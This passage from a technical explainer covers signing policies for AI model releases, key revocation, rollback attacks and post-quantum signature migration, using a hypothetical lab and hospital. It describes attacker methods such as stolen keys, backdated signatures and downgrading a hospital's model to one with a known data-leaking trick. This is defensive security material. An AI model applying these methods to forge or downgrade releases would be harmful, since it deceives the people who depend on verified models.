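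An exception for missing evidence can keep a rule from catching malicious releases. Santos-Grueiro's rule that compares signers' names skips releases without a Sigstore signature. It caught none of the 41 malicious releases because, in his reconstruction, none had a Sigstore signature.

By default, TUF and trust schemas reject a file that has no entry or matching rule. X.509 name constraints accept certificates that lack the relevant kind of name. The web of trust has no rules about artefacts, so the default depends on the user's script. Even a strict default works only if the software applies it every time. For example, a tool that Red Hat ships for Kubernetes checks OMS signatures only for services that someone has labelled for checking.

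Like the errors in the tough library, these mistakes would show up only in tests with bad input. Northlake should test that, under its policy, the software refuses a release signed by the training workflow, a release signed by a stranger, a release with its signature deleted, and an artefact of a type that no rule covers.

### A badge or a check at load time

A hub can check a signature once for all its users and display the result as a badge. Maruseac suggests that people who trust the hub rely on its badge and that others run the check themselves. Few people check signatures by hand, so a badge probably helps more users than a published command does.

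But a badge shows only the result of a check made at the hub. It doesn't cover changes to the files after the user downloads them, and an intruder who controls the hub could alter the files and keep the badge. Programs that download models automatically, as KServe does, may not check for the badge at all. Each hub also defines its own badge, and the badges on NGC and Hugging Face mean different things.

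Hugging Face's badge is hard to check independently because the company doesn't publish the keys. It declined to give Schorlemmer and colleagues access to them, so the researchers couldn't determine why 76.1% of the signed commits from 2023 failed verification.

A check at load time covers any change made after the developer signed, including those at the hub and on the user's own storage. If PyTorch performed it, users who had never heard of model signing could benefit. But someone would have to specify which signer PyTorch should expect for each model. Otherwise PyTorch could check only that a valid signature exists, which is the second mistake above. The computer security team at Ines's hospital could write the rule once and apply it to every model the hospital loads.

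Ownership of the hub matters too. In September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that the purchase still needed regulatory clearance. NVIDIA has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face and describes itself as the site's largest contributor of open models and data.

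If the purchase goes through, NVIDIA will own the company that decides what "Verified" means for NVIDIA's models and its competitors' models. The badge on NVIDIA's models would no longer come from a separate company. If the two companies also shared login or signing systems, one break-in might let an attacker change both a model and its badge. Users of other developers' models would depend on a check controlled by a competitor of those developers. NVIDIA could, for example, give the badge only to models signed in a format that suited its own products.

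There is no evidence that NVIDIA plans to do this, and it has promised to keep Hugging Face open to every model builder and not to require its own chips. Outside concern has focused on competition more broadly. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the question of whether NVIDIA will steer developers towards its products. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that US Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

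Hugging Face could reduce the conflict of interest by publishing the exact rule behind its badge and the keys it uses, so anyone could repeat the check. Users who get Northlake's rule directly from Northlake and apply it when they load Atlas don't need the badge, and their result doesn't depend on who owns the hub.

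## Replacing keys and algorithms after release

A rule about who may sign Atlas can need changing after release because someone has stolen a key or found a weakness in a signature algorithm. Northlake then has to withdraw an authorisation that users' software already accepts. This is hard because model weights may stay in use for years on machines that never go online.

### A release key stolen on March 10

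Suppose, for simplicity, that Northlake signs releases with one key instead of three officers' keys. It signs Atlas 1.0 in January and 1.1 in February. On March 10 a thief copies the key, and on March 20 the thief signs altered weights as Atlas 1.2. Northlake wants users' software to reject the forgery but keep accepting 1.0 and 1.1.

Rejecting every signature dated after March 10 doesn't work, because the signer's own computer supplies the date and the thief can set it to February 20. The verifier needs evidence from someone who doesn't hold the key. Let T be the date of the theft and t the time by which independent evidence shows that the signature existed:

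accept(K, N, F, S) = valid(K, F, S) and authorised(K, N) and t < T

A timestamp service can provide this evidence. It receives a hash of the signature, adds the current time and signs both. Neither the thief nor Northlake can get a timestamp for a past day, so Northlake has to request one whenever it signs. If Northlake isn't sure when the theft happened, it should set T to the earliest plausible date and re-sign any genuine release after that date.

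### Revocation lists in X.509

In a certificate hierarchy, the authority that certified the release key publishes a revocation list, a signed list of the certificates it has withdrawn. The list gives the date the next one is due, and each entry can include the date on which the authority suspects the key was compromised. Alternatively, the user's software can check a single certificate with a server, which requires a network connection.

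Revoking the certificate makes Atlas 1.0 and 1.1 fail path validation along with the forgery. To keep accepting those two releases, the user's software needs an extra rule that checks whether the time t in a signature's timestamp is earlier than the time T in the revocation entry.

The entry also has to stay on the list. The X.509 standard for the internet lets an authority drop a revoked certificate from its list soon after the certificate expires. If the thief had obtained a timestamp for the false Atlas 1.2 on March 20, a verifier in 2030 might find a certificate that was valid on that day and no record of the theft.

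### A cut-off date in Sigstore

A thief gains little from a Sigstore signing key because its certificate expires after 10 minutes. The equivalent attack is taking over the release account on March 10. Rekor, Sigstore's log, has already recorded when Northlake signed 1.0 and 1.1, so the evidence for t requires no extra work.

However, Sigstore has no entry for T. Fulcio doesn't revoke its short-lived certificates, and the thief's certificate is genuine. Users have to change their own policy to accept the old account only for signatures logged before March 10, and a new account after that. The commands that IBM and OpenSSF publish for models specify an account but no cut-off date, so Northlake would have to supply a script.

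### OpenPGP revocation certificates

The owner of an OpenPGP key withdraws it with a revocation certificate signed by that key. The owner should make the certificate in advance and store it apart from the key, in case the key is lost. GnuPG creates one automatically with each new key.

The certificate can give a reason for revoking the key. If the owner has retired or replaced the key, its older signatures remain valid. If someone has stolen it, the standard treats all its signatures as suspect, because the thief can backdate them. If Northlake gave the true reason, its signatures on 1.0 and 1.1 would become suspect too, but if it called the key "retired", a forgery dated February 20 would be accepted as valid. It has to sign both releases again with a new key. The revocation also protects Ines at the hospital only if she fetches it, and many people stopped refreshing keys after the keyserver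 attack of 2019.

### A new schema or a new anchor

In Zhang and colleagues' design for Named Data Networking, a key holder can revoke a key by signing a revocation statement with it. If she has lost the key, she proves her identity to the issuer, which issues the statement instead. Permanent public repositories store these statements. Every certificate in a chain must be unexpired and unrevoked, so the old releases fail verification under this design too until Northlake re-signs them.

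Northlake could also change its trust schema. For example, it could rename the branch for officers' keys:

```
#officer: #lab/"officer-2"/model/person/#KEY <= #releaseDesk
```

Software with the new schema rejects every old release key at the name check, before it looks for a revocation statement. Putting a date in the artefact's name wouldn't help, because the thief would choose the date. If the thief has the trust anchor's key, Northlake still has to set up every device again.

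### Root changes in TUF

With TUF, the holders of the top-level targets keys sign a new delegation that replaces the stolen key. The new release key then signs a list containing the hashes of 1.0 and 1.1. Ines's software accepts those versions because they are on the current list, so it doesn't need to check when they were first signed. But Northlake needs a record of the correct hashes that the thief couldn't alter.

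Replacing a root key takes more care. Suppose version 5 of Northlake's root file lists keys A, B and C and requires two signatures, and a thief steals C:

1. Northlake writes version 6, which lists A, B and a new key, D.
2. Enough old keys to meet version 5's threshold sign the file, and so do enough new keys to meet version 6's. Here A and B can do both.
3. Ines's software, which has version 5, downloads version 6 and checks both thresholds.
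4. It repeats this for version 7 and so on, one version at a time, and checks the expiry date only on the last.

The old keys' signatures show that the existing authority approved the change. The new keys' signatures show that their holders can use them, so a typing error can't leave the repository without a working root. A machine that has been offline for three years can update to the current root this way if Northlake keeps every root file.

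If the thief has two of the three root keys, they can write version 6 instead. The Update Framework's specification then calls for delivering new root keys by a separate route, and warns that safe recovery is "nearly impossible" because the thief may already have installed malware.

### Machines that stay offline

A machine that runs Atlas 1.1 and never installs anything else is in no danger from the stolen key. The risk arises when someone installs the next version from a USB drive. The same drive can carry a current revocation list, Sigstore policy or set of TUF files, signed with keys the thief doesn't have.

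The machine should refuse a new model if that list is missing or too old, since otherwise the thief could supply February's list with the forged weights. If Ines allows lists up to 30 days old, the thief has at most 30 days to use the key against her machines. Each machine also needs a reliable clock, and somebody has to bring a fresh list with every update.

### Old models with genuine signatures

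An attacker may not need a key. Suppose a published trick makes Atlas 1.0 reveal patient records from its training data, and Northlake fixes this in 1.1. Someone with access to the hospital's storage replaces 1.1 with 1.0 and its original signature. The signature passes every check described so far, including t < T, and Dana's favourable report on 1.0 may still be valid, so the attacker can then use the trick.

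The designs differ in how they handle three versions of this attack:

| Design | Attacker renames 1.0 as 1.1 | Attacker offers 1.0 to a machine that has seen 1.1 | Attacker hides 1.1 from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.509, OpenPGP or Sigstore | Fails only if the signed manifest includes the version and the software compares it | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Trust schema | Fails if the software requests an exact version | Succeeds unless Northlake adds a function that remembers versions | Succeeds |
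| TUF | Fails, because the current list has a different hash for 1.1 | Fails if Northlake has removed 1.0, because the software rejects older lists | Works only until the timestamp file expires |

TUF protects the list of files but not the choice of which listed file to install. If Northlake keeps 1.0 on the list for researchers, an attacker who can change the requested path can still get 1.0 installed. The specification also does not protect people who download files by hand, as many users of model weights do.

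A thief with Northlake's TUF timestamp and snapshot keys can sign lists with very high version numbers, so that Northlake's real updates look old. Northlake recovers by replacing those keys in a new root file, which makes users' software discard its stored version numbers.

### When a signature algorithm fails

After an ordinary key theft, Northlake can use its other keys to authenticate the replacement. But if the signature algorithm is broken, an attacker may be able to work out any private key of that type from its public key, possibly including the keys of the root, the timestamp service and the log. The attacker could then forge a timestamp from January, or a TUF root change with all the required old signatures.

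By default, Sigstore signs with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, using the P-256 curve and SHA-256. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes a registry of permitted alternatives, including Ed25519 and RSA. OpenSSF's OMS uses Sigstore's file format for all its signing methods. In 2025, the OMS reference library also used ECDSA for bare keys and company certificates, on P-256 or either of two larger curves.

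A powerful enough quantum computer could break all of these, though nobody is known to have built one. NIST therefore published two replacement signature standards in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) gives NIST's timetable. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms after 2030 at every approved key size.

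### The announcements of December 2026

Two separate findings made the switch more urgent. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems related to ML-DSA. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, an independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack falls far short of breaking NIST's standards. At the sizes NIST specifies, the attack needs more computing resources than known attacks.

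On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA called the AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, it said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible if the danger is serious but some time away.

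On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's results and wanted organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old algorithms but has given no new dates.

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the second finding. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first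 half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

The announcement therefore gives no basis for calling ECDSA or any other particular signature scheme broken. Northlake still has good reason to prepare now, because many of the necessary steps are safe only while its current signatures can be trusted.

### Larger signatures on very large files

Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, gives the sizes for ECDSA and the two larger versions of ML-DSA. The others come from NIST's standards.

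| Algorithm | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 65 bytes | 70 to 72 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA | 32 to 64 bytes | 7,856 to 49,856 bytes |

These increases hardly matter to someone downloading a model. A 140-gigabyte model is about 30 million times the size of an ML-DSA-87 signature, and 2.8 million times the size of the largest SLH-DSA signature.

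They matter more to Sigstore, which logs huge numbers of signatures. Conner compared three designs, starting from a signature file of about 6.5 kilobytes:

- A second, post-quantum signature on the log's records gives a file of about 16.9 kilobytes. Old programs still work, but an attacker who breaks ECDSA can forge certificates, and the log only makes this visible.
- A second signature inside every certificate as well gives about 43.6 kilobytes. Old programs ignore it.
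- One signature for a whole batch of certificates gives about 15.1 kilobytes, but every verifying program has to change and signers have to wait for a batch to fill.

In all three cases Conner compares, the signature on the artefact itself is still ECDSA, so Northlake would also need its own post-quantum key.

Protecting existing signatures can take less work. Hayden-IO's *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm* proposes adding an ML-DSA signature to the log's checkpoint, the signed top hash that covers all entries so far. If ECDSA later failed, users could set a cut-off as they would for the stolen release key, but at a position in the log, say entry 9,000,000, instead of a date. They would accept an ECDSA signature on Atlas 1.0 at entry 5,000,000 if the checkpoint's ML-DSA signature was valid, but require post-quantum signatures on anything after the cut-off.

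Outside parties called witnesses also sign the checkpoint to guard against an operator who keeps two versions of the log. Transparency.dev warns that this safeguard fails if an attacker can forge the witnesses' signatures, so the witnesses need new keys too.

### Re-signing, new roots and new verifiers

Re-signing Atlas is quick. The officers compare the old manifest's hashes with their records and sign it with ML-DSA. Users download a few kilobytes and keep their weights. The old hashes are still useful because a break in elliptic curves doesn't affect SHA-256.

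But Northlake can't re-sign Kestrel's quantised versions or Dana's reports, because those signatures record other people's claims. If Kestrel has closed, nobody can renew its signature. The hospital can check the file while the old signature is still reliable, then record the file's hash in a list signed with its own new key.

The new root has to reach every verifier by a route that verifier trusts. As long as ECDSA is secure, Northlake can announce the new root with the old root's signature, but once ECDSA is broken, anyone could forge that announcement. TUF allows any signature scheme, so Northlake can switch algorithms through an ordinary root change. However, a machine that stays offline until after the break can no longer rely on the chain of old root files, so someone has to bring it the new root in person. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security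 Systems* reports a similar NSA warning that roots of trust built into hardware may be impossible to update after purchase.

The new signatures also give no protection until users' software checks them. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* lists the NSA's steps, which include an inventory of existing cryptography, new certificate authorities and roots, reissued certificates and re-signed software. The agency warns against leaving the old settings switched on afterwards. This matters for models that carry both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature during the transition. If the user's software accepts either one, an attacker who can forge ECDSA signatures can just delete the ML-DSA signature, so updated software should require ML-DSA.

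That requirement has to come from the user's policy, not the downloaded file. Trail of Bits cites programs that read the algorithm from the login token itself and accepted "none", so anyone could forge a token. The permitted algorithms are therefore part of a key's scope. Updating the software can also be slow. Conner found that the standard cryptography library of Go, the language Sigstore uses, rejected ML-DSA keys, and that databases and message formats assumed small signatures.

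Experts disagree about which version of ML-DSA to choose. In March, Hayden-IO (2026) reported that cryptographers agreed ML-DSA-44 was sufficient for signing. After Anthropic's lattice papers, the review group advised using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. For model releases, the review group's advice seems better because a few extra kilobytes hardly matter.

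An older kind of hash-based signature, which includes LMS, is harder to recommend. Each key can sign only a fixed number of times, and the signer has to track which parts of the key have been used, because reusing one can allow forgeries. A key limited to 1,024 signatures would last less than 43 days if it signed a TUF timestamp file every hour. The model in *State Machine Model for The Update Framework (TUF)* (Romansky, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2025) accounts for this by having the root approve a new key whenever one runs out. Sigstore (2025) considers such schemes very difficult to implement safely.

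SLH-DSA doesn't require the signer to keep such a count. It suits a root key, which is rarely used to sign, and it relies mainly on the hash function being secure, which the manifest already depends on. Northlake could install both an ML-DSA root key and an SLH-DSA root key on each machine before sending it to an offline site, and require signatures under both. An attacker would then have to break both schemes to forge a release, and nobody would have to visit the machine if only one scheme failed.
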